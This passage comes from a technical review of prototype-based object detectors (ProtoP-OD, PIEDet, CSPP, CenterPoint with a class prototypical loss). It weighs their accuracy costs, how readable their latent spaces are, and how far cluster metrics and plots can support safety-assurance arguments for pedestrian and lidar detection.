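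Placing prototypes at right angles also has a drawback for an auditor. Two prototypes of length 1 at right angles are always 1.41 apart, so the prototype for "bus" is no closer to "car" than to "cat". The distances between prototypes therefore don't indicate which classes the detector is likely to confuse. They also don't show that the classes' latent vectors are well separated, because the vector of a badly lit bus can still lie halfway between the prototypes for "bus" and "car". An auditor has to measure the latent vectors themselves to check how well the classes are separated.

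### Matching regions of a fitting size

PIEDet's other loss matches prototypes with regions of the image. For each map and class, training uses a label map with a 1 at every position inside a box of that class and a 0 elsewhere. The background's label map has a 1 wherever no class does. In the version published as *HiProto*, the loss compares these labels Y with the scores S by binary cross-entropy:

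$$L_{\text{match}}=-\frac{1}{C\,H\,W}\sum_{k,i,j}\Big[Y_k\log S_k+(1-Y_k)\log(1-S_k)\Big]$$

C is the number of classes including background, and H and W are the height and width of the map. At a position inside a car's box, a car score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a background score of 0.3 adds 0.36.

The loss weights every position in the box equally, so it trains the car prototype on the corners as much as on the middle. An elliptical object that touches all four sides of its box leaves 21% of the area as background, and a pedestrian with legs apart leaves more. If typical surroundings keep appearing inside the boxes, the loss pulls them towards the class's prototype. ProtoP-OD reduces that risk by using Gaussian weights, which are close to zero at the corners.

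On the finest map, large objects cause a different problem. A latent vector there may cover only a smooth piece of a car door, which could belong to many things. Xiang and colleagues therefore let each map learn only from objects whose width and height are both within a limit. They set the limit to 4 times the spacing of positions on the finest map, 8 times on the middle map, and the full image height on the coarsest. This gives:

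| Map | Spacing of positions | Largest object used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | 8 pixels | 32 pixels |
| Middle | 16 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Coarsest | 32 pixels | image height |

A pedestrian's box of 66 × 160 pixels therefore trains only the coarsest map's person prototype. A box of 30 × 70 pixels trains the prototypes of the middle and coarsest maps, and a box of 12 × 30 pixels trains all three, because there is no lower limit on box size. Without this rule, adding the matching loss alone made the detector less accurate on two of three test sets.

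The rule also changes the meaning of "background". In the *HiProto* formulas, an object that is too large for a map is left out of its class's label map, so the background's label map has a 1 at the object's positions. The door of a nearby car counts as background on the finest map. An auditor should take a strong background response on that map to mean "no small object here", because the position could still be on the side of a bus.

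The same limits restrict how far from a position each map can place the edges of a box. On the finest map, the maximum is 32 pixels, so its boxes can't be large. When Xiang and colleagues used the maps one at a time, the finest worked best for small objects, the middle one for medium-sized objects and the coarsest for large ones. Unmodified YOLOv8 already had much of this specialization by size, so PIEDet's rule mainly strengthens it.

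PIEDet uses its prototypes only to compute class scores. A separate branch with its own layers predicts the box coordinates, as one does for the heights in CSPP, so the prototypes can't explain a misplaced box. Because there is one prototype per class and map, the response maps don't separate an object's parts, and a strong "car" response doesn't show whether the wheels or the windscreen mattered. The maps don't separate individual objects either, so two cars parked side by side may form a single bright region. An auditor explaining one of the two boxes then has to decide which part of the region belongs to it.

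### Prototypes that exist only during training

*Class Prototypical Loss for Enhanced Feature Separation in 3D Object Detection*, by Perez, Agudo and colleagues, uses prototypes to train a detector but leaves them out of the finished model. The detector, CenterPoint, works on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses to produce a cloud of points in space. Like CSP, it predicts object centres, but on a map of the scene viewed from above. A second stage uses features from five points on each predicted box, 330 numbers in all, to correct the box and its confidence.

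For each class, Perez and colleagues collect these 330-number vectors from the annotated objects in the training data. They leave out objects with fewer than 60 lidar points because such objects may not be representative. The class's prototype is the mean of the remaining vectors together with their covariance matrix, which shows how much each number varies and which numbers tend to vary together. Unlike CSPP's prototypes, which are points in the latent space, these prototypes also describe the usual spread around the mean.

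Mahalanobis distance takes this spread into account. For a latent vector z and a class with mean μ and covariance matrix S, it is

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose that the latent vectors of trucks had only two numbers, one that increases with length and one that increases with height. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, because longer trucks tend to be taller. Then

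$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78&-2.22\\-2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix}$$

A long, tall truck at (1, 1) and a long, low one at (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary terms, at a distance of 1.41. Their Mahalanobis distances are

$$d(1,1)=\sqrt{2.78-4.44+2.78}\approx1.05,\qquad d(1,-1)=\sqrt{2.78+4.44+2.78}\approx3.16$$

The long, low truck is three times as far away because its combination of features is unusual for the class. If the two numbers were uncorrelated and had equal variances, Mahalanobis distance would equal ordinary distance times a constant.

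The class prototypical loss is the average Mahalanobis distance from annotated objects to the prototype of their own class. Perez and colleagues add it to CenterPoint's usual losses in the second stage of training, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.1. In the example, it pulls the vector at (1, −1) three times as hard as the one at (1, 1). CSPP's cluster loss would pull both equally, which conflicts with the detector's need to preserve differences in size. A loss based on Mahalanobis distance penalizes differences less when they are normal within the class.

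Each vector has 330 numbers, so a class's covariance matrix has no inverse unless the class has at least 331 training objects, and a reliable estimate takes many more. This requirement is manageable for the ten classes of nuScenes, the driving dataset that Perez and colleagues use, but it could rule out the method for rare classes, which are often the ones an auditor worries about.

### Why the prototypes can collapse

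Perez and colleagues first compute the prototypes once and keep them fixed. They also try recomputing the prototypes after every pass through the data because the latent vectors keep changing during training, but this can go wrong.

The first is that the covariances shrink without limit. The loss pulls each class's vectors together, so the next covariance matrix is smaller. Because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread, the same deviation from the mean then counts as a larger distance, and the loss pulls harder. This cycle has no natural end because, for any group of vectors, the average squared Mahalanobis distance to the group's own mean equals the number of dimensions, here 330, however tightly the vectors cluster. Recomputing the prototypes therefore cancels most of the preceding drop in the loss.

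Perez and colleagues prevent this by dividing the inverse covariance matrix by the average absolute value of its entries. In the truck example, that average is 2.5, and the two distances become 0.67 and 2.0, so the long, low truck is still three times as far away. If every vector moved to half its distance from the mean, the divided matrix would stay the same, and the measured distances would halve as they should.

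The second failure is that the means of different classes move closer together, which can also make the loss small. An additional loss counters this by averaging 1/d, where d is the distance from an object to the prototype of each other class. A distance of 0.5 contributes 2, while a distance of 10 contributes 0.1, so this loss mainly separates classes that are close enough to confuse.

### How far the classes move apart

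To measure the effect, Perez and colleagues divided the average distance between objects of two different classes by the average distance between objects of the same class. A ratio of 1 means that the classes are not separated by this measure. In the ordinary CenterPoint detector, the average ratio for similar classes, such as trucks and buses or bicycles and motorcycles, was 1.10. The full method raised it to 1.25. For dissimilar classes, the ratio rose from 1.39 to 2.26.

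The figures for the ordinary detector also show little sign of neural collapse, in which training gathers the vectors of each class tightly around the class mean. Distances within a class would then have been close to 0 and the ratios far higher. Class means would give an auditor a poor description of how this detector distinguishes trucks from buses. But its latent space still has some structure. When Perez and colleagues trained another version with all ten classes merged into one and plotted its latent vectors in two dimensions, most classes still formed separate groups. Much of the separation can therefore come from differences between the objects themselves, without class labels.

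The version with the widest separation left out both the correction to the covariance matrix and the loss between classes, and it was less accurate than the complete method. Neither the separation ratio nor accuracy would therefore be a safe substitute for the other.

After training, CenterPoint computes its boxes, classes and confidences exactly as before, with the same amount of computation. An auditor can keep the means and covariances to measure how unusual a new detection is for its class, but the detector doesn't use these prototypes. Anyone could fit the same kind of prototypes to an ordinary CenterPoint model after training, but the loss makes them describe the latent vectors better.

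### What each design makes readable

ProtoP-OD needs two rows in this comparison, because the choice of normalisation decides how much of the information a reader can take in.

| Design | What passes through the prototypes | What an auditor can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoP-OD with winner-takes-all | Everything the transformer receives about the image, as one prototype per position | The complete map of winning prototypes | Why the backbone's features led to each winner, and how the transformer turned the map into boxes |
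| ProtoP-OD with softmax | Everything the transformer receives about the image, as 300 activations per position | The strongest prototypes at each position | The information in the weak activations, as well as the backbone and the transformer |
| PIEDet | The class scores | Where and on which map each class scores high | Which features produced the score, which object a response belongs to, and how the detector placed the box |
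| Class prototypical loss | Nothing in the finished detector | How unusual a detection's latent vector is for its class | How the detector computed the box, class and confidence |

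## What the structure costs in accuracy

A detector that an auditor can partly interpret is of little use if it misses more pedestrians than the one it replaces. Papers on structured detectors mostly report a small loss of accuracy or a gain, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A structured detector can be more accurate than a weakened version of the ordinary detector and still be far less accurate than the published version.

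### CSPP against a simplified CSP

Feifel and colleagues compared CSPP with a simplified CSP that they trained themselves. It leaves out the offset head and weight averaging, a technique in which the final detector uses a running average of the weights from training. CSPP has neither, so the comparison is even in these respects. Both detectors also had the same thresholds and could return at most 1,000 boxes per image. The table gives the LAMR on CityPersons, where lower is better:

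| Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavily hidden people | Small people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published CSP | 11.00% | 49.30% | 16.00% |
| Published CSP without offset head | 11.40% | 49.90% | 18.20% |
| Simplified CSP | 14.90% | 53.85% | 21.18% |
| CSPP with one prototype | 14.72% | 52.31% | 19.82% |
| CSPP with four prototypes | 13.78% | 49.18% | 20.68% |

On the reasonable subset, CSPP with four prototypes is 1.12 percentage points better than the simplified CSP and 2.78 points worse than the published one. The simplified version has no offset head, but the published detector loses only 0.4 points without it, so the other 3.5 points of the gap between them must come from weight averaging or other differences in training. Prototypes might add less to a well-trained CSP if they partly make up for what the simplified version lacks.

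The baseline figure is also uncertain, because Feifel and colleagues give 14.90% in their table but 15.52% in their text. The 0.62-point difference is more than three times the gain from a single prototype, and they report no spread over repeated runs, so the result for one prototype is best treated as a tie with the baseline. The gain from four prototypes is more convincing because it appears in all seven subsets they tested, although these overlap. It is largest for heavily hidden people. Feifel and colleagues didn't tune the number of prototypes, so another number might do better.

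### A stronger baseline, but few pedestrians

Feifel's dissertation started from a stronger ordinary detector, CSO, which has an offset head. With the MDLA feature extractor, CSO had an LAMR of 9.6%, better than the published CSP. Feifel then compared it with a prototype-based version, using his own miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians. With prototypes, this rate fell from 2.18% to 0.92% for nearby pedestrians but rose from 5.07% to 6.89% in the next distance zone.

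A second version of the score counts only "ghost detections" as false positives, not boxes that are misplaced or the wrong size. For nearby people, this score fell from 1.16% to 0.16%. A sevenfold improvement where a miss is most dangerous would be important, but the validation images contain only 416 such people, so missing one person gives a miss rate of 0.24%. The average can be lower than that only if the detector missed nobody at one or more of the false-positive levels. The score is a geometric mean, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the evaluation code has to replace zero with some small number, which affects the score.

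That number can dominate the result. Suppose the score uses nine levels, like the ordinary LAMR, and the code replaces zero with one ten-billionth. A miss rate of 1.27% at eight levels and no misses at the ninth would then give a score of 0.16%. The score could therefore be a seventh of the baseline's even if the detector were no better at most levels.

The results also depend on the selection criterion, because Feifel keeps the version of the model with the best validation score. CSO's ghost-only miss rate for nearby people was 2.61% when he selected by the ordinary LAMR, and 1.16% when he retrained it and selected by the new score. This difference is larger than the one he found between CSO and the prototype-based detector. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that prototypes improve a strong detector, though it gives no sign that they ruin one.

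### Concept vectors on synthetic images and photographs

CPD, the detector with concept vectors for body parts, can be compared closely with CSOS, a baseline that predicts the same boxes and parts with ordinary layers. On synthetic images, Feifel found almost no difference between them. CPD lowered the ghost-only miss rate for nearby people from 2.71% to 2.44% with MDLA, but raised it from 3.24% to 3.38% with HRNet, a larger backbone. At one false positive per image, CPD missed 1.92% and CSOS 1.73%, a difference of about four people out of 2,083. At 0.1 ghost detections per image, CPD missed about four fewer people than CSOS.

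On labelled photographs, the detector was clearly less accurate with concept vectors. Feifel and colleagues' 2023 paper on ConDA reports an LAMR of 14.2% for CPD and 9.0% for the counterpart with an ordinary part branch. Adding an hourglass module, which repeatedly shrinks and enlarges the feature map, narrowed the gap to 13.3% against 10.8%. The CPD model with 14.2% is the one that failed to mark any heads, so something probably went wrong in its training, and a better-trained CPD might lose less accuracy.

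Feifel and colleagues see the main benefit of concept vectors in generalisation from synthetic images to photographs. ConDA reduced the LAMR on photographs from 39.6% to 23.0%, but most of this gain came from other changes:

| Training on synthetic images | LAMR on photographs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 39.6% | |
| With body-part labels and an hourglass module | 35.6% | −4.0 |
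| With concept vectors instead of the ordinary part branch | 34.0% | −1.6 |
| With varied textures and a gradual start to training | 28.7% | −5.3 |
| With unlabelled photographs added (ConDA) | 23.0% | −5.7 |

The change to concept vectors accounts for 1.6 of the 16.6 points. Without the hourglass module, they made the detector worse, raising the LAMR from 36.4% to 41.0%. Ordinary training settings had larger effects than the structure. Slowly increasing the size of the training steps at the start raised the LAMR from 34.0% to 39.4% on its own and helped only when combined with the varied textures. The concept vectors may also have contributed to the last two gains, but Feifel and colleagues report no run with an ordinary part branch at those stages.

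The part maps benefited more clearly, with the average IoU between predicted and labelled parts rising from 48.5% to 62.1% when concept vectors replaced the ordinary branch. Feifel's dissertation repeats the comparison with different synthetic images, where concept vectors improved both the boxes and the part maps. But labels on real photographs still helped far more than any of these methods. With those labels, the detector with an ordinary part branch reached 9.0%, compared with ConDA's 23.0% (lower is better).

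### The price of ProtoP-OD's prototype layer

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy most carefully. They trained each version of ProtoP-OD three times on COCO and kept all other settings the same. The detector had an mAP of 40.0 without the prototype neck, 38.3 with it, and 38.0 with both the neck and the alignment loss. Training and running the detector with winner-takes-all alone gave 33.3. The standard deviation was below 0.2 in every case, so chance can't explain the drop of 1.7 from the neck. The further drop of 0.3 from the alignment loss is less certain.

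Even this comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, because the baseline is a reduced Deformable DETR. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues give it only two encoder layers and, because the neck requires it, a single feature map instead of several. The Deformable DETR that Liu and colleagues used to test DAB-DETR's queries had an mAP of 46.3. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the 6.3-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the structure alone, but a user who replaces a full Deformable DETR with ProtoP-OD may lose more than 2 points. A better-tuned neck might reduce the loss, since Rath-Manakidis and colleagues couldn't tune their settings systematically when one run took about 40 hours.

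To find out what a user gets in return, they define four readability scores. Lower is better for all of them:

- Exclusion error is the share of activation at a position that doesn't belong to the strongest prototype, averaged over the image. If three prototypes have activations of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, it is 46%.
- Alignment error is the share of activation that belongs to prototypes of the wrong class. It gives more weight to the positions that receive more of a detection's attention.
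- Perplexity measures how many different prototypes the detector uses across an image.
- The average number of active prototypes counts those with an activation above zero at each position.

Perplexity is the least obvious of the four. If ā is a prototype's average activation over all positions, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k \bar a_k \ln \bar a_k\Big)$$

An image that activates four prototypes equally has a perplexity of 4. If one of the four has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, the perplexity is about 2.6.

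The versions are listed here in order of falling accuracy:

| Version | mAP | Exclusion error | Alignment error | Perplexity | Active prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment loss | 38.3 | 89.0% | 96.9% | 168 | 300 |
| Standard | 38.0 | 65.6% | 20.9% | 71.5 | 300 |
| 150 prototypes | 37.8 | 63.7% | 20.7% | 51.0 | 150 |
| Sparsemax | 36.7 | 62.7% | 22.6% | 33.4 | 8.5 |
| Strong alignment loss | 35.8 | 51.7% | 14.4% | 51.0 | 300 |
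| Winner-takes-all | 33.3 | 0% | 27.9% | 22.6 | 1 |

Structure can make the latent space somewhat more readable with little loss of accuracy. The alignment loss removes most of the alignment error and lowers mAP by 0.3 points, and halving the number of prototypes lowers it by at most another 0.2. Beyond that, further improvements reduce accuracy more. Raising the weight of the alignment loss from 0 to 0.5 cut the alignment error by 73 percentage points and lowered mAP by 0.4. Raising it from 2 to 8 cut the error by only 3 more percentage points and lowered mAP by 1.7.

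The scores also don't improve together. Winner-takes-all gives the simplest maps, but its prototypes match the object's class less often than the standard version's. Its exclusion error of 0% and its single active prototype follow from its definition, so they aren't experimental findings. All four scores are calculated from activations and attention, without testing whether people understand the maps. The version with 150 prototypes has better scores than the standard one, even though it includes the person prototype that also responds to background.

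A larger backbone can make up for the accuracy lost by adding the neck. With ResNet-101 instead of ResNet-50, ProtoP-OD reached 40.7, slightly above the ResNet-50 detector without a neck. However, the larger backbone needs more computing time, and it would presumably improve the detector without a neck too.

### PIEDet's gains in darkness, fog and clear weather

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, report gains over YOLOv8 on all four datasets that they tested. They measure mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is less strict than the averaged score for ProtoP-OD:

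| Dataset | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (photographs in low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (photographs in haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012 with synthetic fog | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| VOC2012 without fog | 62.3 | 66.3 |

The improvement on clear images suggests that the method does more than compensate for poor visibility. PIEDet is slightly smaller and faster than YOLOv8, so extra computing power doesn't explain the gain.

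Xiang and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so we can't tell how much their results would vary with another seed. This matters most for RTTS, where the test set has only 433 images and the gain is smallest. Another table lists the RTTS baseline as 74.6, which reduces the gain from 1.6 to 1.4 points.

The paper also doesn't test PIEDet on COCO, which has 80 classes. The largest number of classes it tests is 20, in VOC2012, and the other two datasets have 12 and 5. PIEDet pushes the prototypes of all classes towards right angles with each other, which might work less well when many classes are similar.

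Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method in several combinations:

| Added to YOLOv8 | ExDark | RTTS | Synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 74.6 | 58.9 |
| Region matching | 58.6 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| Singular-value loss | 66.5 | 73.9 | 62.8 |
| Both losses | 64.9 | 74.2 | 62.2 |
| Region matching with size limits | 65.1 | 75.4 | 60.3 |
| Both losses with size limits | 69.1 | 76.0 | 63.7 |

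On ExDark, region matching lowered mAP by 5.8 points when used alone and helped only when combined with the size limits. These limits also apply to the box branch, so part of PIEDet's gain may come from better boxes. The comparison doesn't include a run with the size limits and no prototype losses, which would separate the two effects.

The gain also depends on the exact limits. When Xiang and colleagues halved the limits for the two finer maps, the mAP fell to 74.5 on RTTS and 58.8 on synthetic fog, almost exactly the baseline's level. They chose the limits from this comparison and describe no separate validation set. The test images therefore probably influenced the choice, which would make the reported gain somewhat too high.

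### Lidar detection with a loss used only in training

Perez and colleagues tested their class prototypical loss on nuScenes with a single lidar frame and with ten frames combined. With one frame, which gives a sparse point cloud, the loss raised CenterPoint's mAP from 42.7 to as much as 46.6. With ten frames, the mAP rose from 67.0 to as much as 68.8.

These results are from the best of four variants in each setting. The variant that did best with one frame did worst with ten, so developers can't assume they would get the best result on their own data. But all four variants beat the baseline in both settings, by at least 2.8 points with one frame and 0.5 with ten.

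The gains were largest for easily confused classes. With one frame, the best variant raised average precision from 33.8 to 44.6 for motorcycles and from 5.9 to 13.3 for construction vehicles, but only from 75.1 to 77.2 for cars. With ten frames, the best variant gained 6.3 points for bicycles and lost 2.2 for barriers. A variant can therefore improve on average while getting worse on a class that matters to the user.

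### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

According to Feifel, the idea that making a model more interpretable makes it less accurate comes from a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He also cites Cynthia Rudin, who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a more interpretable model doesn't have to be less accurate. Feifel takes his own results as support for Rudin's view.

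The claim is only that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, so one convincing example would be enough. The finished CenterPoint doesn't use its prototypes, and CPD computes its boxes without its concept vectors, so their predictions are no easier to read than before and neither detector can serve as the example. CSPP, PIEDet and Feifel's later prototype-based detector each matched or beat their closest baseline on at least some measures, but without repeated runs. Wu and colleagues' R-CNN with latent parts also stayed within two points of its baseline. These results make it likely that a detector can compute its centre or class scores from prototypes without a noticeable loss.

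But this is a modest form of interpretability, because it replaces only a scoring layer that already worked much like a comparison with prototypes. ProtoP-OD with winner-takes-all makes much more of the detector's information readable, but it loses 6.7 points. Rudin's claim may still hold for such designs, though none of the detectors here is evidence for it.

### Helpful losses and harmful layers

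The results may be mixed because losses that shape the latent space can improve accuracy, while layers that discard information reduce it. Perez and colleagues' results support the claim about losses, because their method improved the detector through training alone. Without any size limits, PIEDet's singular-value loss also raised accuracy on two of three datasets.

But such losses can also reduce accuracy, as region matching alone did on ExDark. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the singular-value loss with a penalty on the angles between pairs of prototypes, mAP fell to 62.9 on ExDark and 54.7 on synthetic fog, below unmodified YOLOv8 on both. In ProtoP-OD, increasing the weight of the alignment loss from 0 to 8 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with the same neck. A shaping loss seems to help only if the arrangement it favours suits the detection task and the loss isn't weighted too heavily.

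The second half relies almost entirely on ProtoP-OD. Its accuracy falls as the neck passes on less information, from 38.0 with softmax to 36.7 with sparsemax and 33.3 with winner-takes-all. But even the softmax neck lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, although it could in principle pass on everything it receives. The information may be present but too hard for the transformer to use.

Another experiment by Rath-Manakidis and colleagues points to difficulties in training. They applied winner-takes-all to 75% of the training images, then tested the detector with softmax so that the neck discarded nothing extra. The mAP was still only 34.3, so most of the drop to 33.3 had already occurred. The detector had to learn to work with two kinds of input, and the workaround for training through winner-takes-all gives only approximate corrections. A better training method might therefore recover some of the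 lost accuracy without making the maps less readable.

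## Checking the trained latent space against requirements

The justification for CSPP's small loss of accuracy was that a structured detector is easier to defend in a safety argument. Feifel and colleagues borrowed their method from aviation. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones and write source code directly from those. They also record the links in both directions, so an auditor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or a piece of code back to the requirement behind it.

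A detector's learned features aren't in its source code, so Feifel and colleagues add "DNN artifacts", which are learned parameters with a stated purpose, as a link between the requirements and the code. Only parameters after the latent space qualify, so the backbone is excluded.

### From one requirement to named parameters

They start from a single high-level requirement, that the latent space of a pedestrian detector shall be interpretable, and derive six low-level ones:

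1. The latent space has an explicit structure.
2. Latent vectors contain features that describe a pedestrian's centre.
3. Confidence scores come from an interpretable calculation.
4. The threshold for accepting a detection comes from statistics of the training data.
5. The detector combines the outputs of several prototypes linearly.
6. The detector predicts a pedestrian's size from the latent vectors.

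A table called a traceability matrix links these requirements to four groups of parameters and five pieces of source code, such as the distance measure and the loss.

For requirement 4, the relevant parameters are the prototypes and the batch normalisation that follows them. With four prototypes, the normalisation stores eight numbers, a mean and a variance for each. An auditor who suspects that the threshold doesn't suit night-time images can recalculate these numbers on such images and compare them with the stored values.

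For requirement 5, the relevant parameters are the prototypes and the four weights with which CSPP adds up their normalised similarities.

These requirements are more specific than any an auditor could write for the 257 numbers in CSP's ordinary centre head. But requirement 5 exists only because CSPP has several prototypes, and an ordinary CSP already meets requirement 6. The list mostly describes a design that Feifel and colleagues had already chosen, whereas under DO-178C developers derive the design from the requirements. None of the six covers missed pedestrians.

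### Tracing and testing

The matrix shows which component should meet a requirement, but not whether it does. CSPP's normalisation uses training statistics, as requirement 4 specifies, but Feifel and colleagues still set the final confidence threshold of 0.1 by hand. The requirement is therefore only partly met, which the matrix cannot record.

Feifel and colleagues link the prototypes to all six requirements, but the link to the size requirement is weaker than some of the others. The finished detector calculates height without the prototypes. They affect height only through training, when they help shape the vectors that the scale head uses.

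An auditor can verify requirements 3, 5 and 6 largely by reading the code, because they concern the form of the calculation. Requirement 2 depends on what the network has learned, so the auditor has to examine the trained model to verify it. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that, although the loss is designed to structure the latent space, somebody still has to demonstrate that training worked as intended.

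### Two plots of CSPP's latent space

Their demonstration consists of two plots, which sort latent vectors into correct detections, false alarms, misses and background.

The first plot uses t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that neighbours stay neighbours. For each vector, t-SNE converts the distances to all others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|z_i-z_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

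A near neighbour has a high probability and a distant vector has almost none. The method sets the width σ separately for each vector so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then places one point on the page for each vector, computes similar probabilities from the distances between the points, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

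In the plot for CSPP, correct detections gather around the four prototypes, and background vectors lie towards the outside of each group. False alarms and misses lie in between. Feifel and colleagues describe this as a transition area where wrong decisions become more likely, and suggest that a dense group of misses would point to a systematic failure.

The t-SNE plot can't show how far any vector is from a prototype, which is the distance CSPP uses to make its decision. If one group of vectors is ten times as spread out as another, its widths σ will also be about ten times as large, so the probabilities will be about the same and t-SNE will draw both groups at about the same size. Wide gaps are unreliable too, because the probability between two distant groups is close to zero whether they are far apart or very far apart. An auditor therefore can't draw CSPP's boundary between pedestrian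 and background on the plot.

The sample is also small, since the plot covers only the first 16 validation images. The validation set averages about six pedestrians per image, so these images would contain roughly 94 people, and fewer after excluding those who are very small or largely hidden.

The second plot avoids these problems. It shows the similarities between latent vectors and prototypes on the "reasonable" validation subset as box plots, which give the median and spread of each set of values. Correct detections and background are well separated. However, one sentence in the text says that the prototypes generally have smaller distances to the background than to correct detections. This contradicts the caption and the paper's argument, so "distances" is probably a slip for "similarities".

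The axis of the box plots runs from 0.1 to 0.7, which corresponds to distances of about 9.5 and 1.0 under CSPP's similarity formula. Even good matches therefore seem to lie about 1 away from their prototype, and the maximum distance is 16.

### Why false alarms and misses lie near the prototypes

False alarms are necessarily close to the prototypes too, because CSPP reports a detection only where the similarity is high enough. The same selection applies to correct detections, so their closeness is weak evidence that the latent space represents pedestrians well. It would be better to compare all annotated pedestrian centres, detected or not, with background.

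The misses are more informative because people, not the detector, marked where those pedestrians are. Feifel and colleagues explain that a miss can lie near a prototype because the weighted sum over all four prototypes is still too low, or because the detector found the person but drew a box of the wrong size.

An auditor could sort misses by the distance from each missed person's latent vector to the nearest prototype. If the vector is near a prototype, the backbone probably worked and a later step failed. If it is far from every prototype, the problem is more likely in the backbone. Sorting misses this way helps in deciding what to repair, but it doesn't require prototypes. In an ordinary CSP, an auditor can do the same with the centre head's confidence at each missed person's annotated centre.

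Feifel and colleagues call their evidence qualitative. They say that a conclusive safety argument needs test cases for each requirement and metrics that show whether the detector passes.

### Measuring how well the latent space is arranged

Feifel's dissertation proposes two such metrics. He calls them assurance metrics because they measure properties of the model that should support a safety argument, rather than counting the pedestrians it misses. One is the IoU between predicted and labelled body parts, computed only for clearly visible pedestrians at a given range. The other, cluster quality, measures how the latent space is arranged.

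Cluster quality is based on the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups:

$$SC=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is a vector's average distance to members of its own group, and b is its distance to the nearest other group. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Feifel objects that background doesn't form a compact group, so the coefficient could be low even if all body parts were well separated from it. He therefore measures both distances from the concept vector. For the leg vector, for example, a is the distance to latent vectors from legs, and b is the distance to background vectors.

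He also uses percentiles, so that a few labelling errors don't decide the result. For the strictest version, the formula is

$$CQ_{0.99}=\frac{b_{0.01}-a_{0.99}}{\max(a_{0.99},\,b_{0.01})}$$

where 99% of leg vectors are closer to the leg vector than the first distance, a₀.₉₉, and 99% of background vectors are further away than the second, b₀.₀₁. (The dissertation prints the numerator the other way round, which would give good separation a negative score.) If these distances are 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.6. Other versions use the 95th and 5th percentiles or the two medians, and the reported score is the mean over the four body parts.

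Even the strictest version leaves out the 1% of background vectors closest to the concept vector. In an image with 131,072 positions, that is up to 1,300 positions, the ones most likely to be mistaken for a body part. It also leaves out the 1% of part vectors furthest from the concept vector, which may belong to the people the detector represents worst.

### Cluster quality with and without concept vectors

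Feifel computed these scores for CPD and for its ordinary counterpart, CSOS, on synthetic validation images. CSOS has no concept vectors, so he averaged its latent vectors for each labelled part and measured distances from the averages.

| Measure | CSOS | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette coefficient | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index, in millions (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Davies–Bouldin index (lower is better) | 1.61 | 1.60 |
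| Cluster quality, 99% version | −0.19 | 0.91 |
| Cluster quality, 95% version | −0.03 | 0.91 |
| Cluster quality, medians | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices are other standard measures of grouping. CPD scores better in every comparison, but the Davies–Bouldin scores are almost the same, and the largest differences are on the measure that Feifel designed.

CPD's scores also don't fit the definition. The 99% version compares a larger distance for the parts with a smaller one for the background than the median version does, so its score can never be higher. This holds for CSOS, but CPD has a 99% score of 0.91 and a median score of 0.85. Feifel must have calculated at least some of these values differently from the printed formula, so the medians are the safest basis for a comparison.

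A median score of 0.85 means that a typical part vector's distance from its concept vector is about 15% of a typical background vector's. For CSOS the figure is 48%. If these are squared distances, as in CPD's calculations, the ordinary distances are about 39% and 69%, a smaller difference.

Feifel concludes that the latent space of CSOS has no interpretable structure, because the distances of parts and background overlap heavily. But with the same feature extractor, MDLA, CSOS marks the body parts of nearby pedestrians almost as accurately as CPD, with an average IoU of 90.0% compared with 91.0%. The information must therefore be in its latent space in some other form. For example, leg vectors might be spread along a line from (1, −5) to (1, 5), with an average of (1, 0), and background vectors along a line from (0, −5) to (0, 5). A leg vector at (1, 5) is 5 away from the leg average, while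 a background vector at (0, 0) is only 1 away, so distance to the average doesn't reliably separate legs from background. Checking whether the first number is above 0.5 separates them perfectly.

A better baseline would therefore fit such a rule to the ordinary detector. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Schwalbe (2022) does this for several object detectors. She leaves the trained network unchanged and trains a simple linear model on one of its layers to recognise a concept such as "eye" from a few labelled examples. The model's weights serve as the concept vector. She uses these vectors to check requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", and reports that the checks found a substantial number of errors while the detector was running. Feifel didn't compare CPD with a fitted model of this kind, so his results don't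 show that concept vectors have to be built in.

### The prototype-based detector

Feifel gives no cluster scores for his prototype-based detector. He relies on a plot of distances from each prototype, in which he finds correct detections clearly separated from background. He gives no plot for the detector's ordinary baseline, CSO.

Even if every correct detection were at a distance of 2.42 from a prototype and every background position at 2.44, the two ends of the plot's narrow range, the cluster quality would be only 0.008. The detector can use such small differences because batch normalisation divides them by their standard deviation. But it is misleading to tell an auditor that pedestrian centres are close to a prototype and background is far from it, when both are almost equally far away.

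### A significance test that could hardly fail

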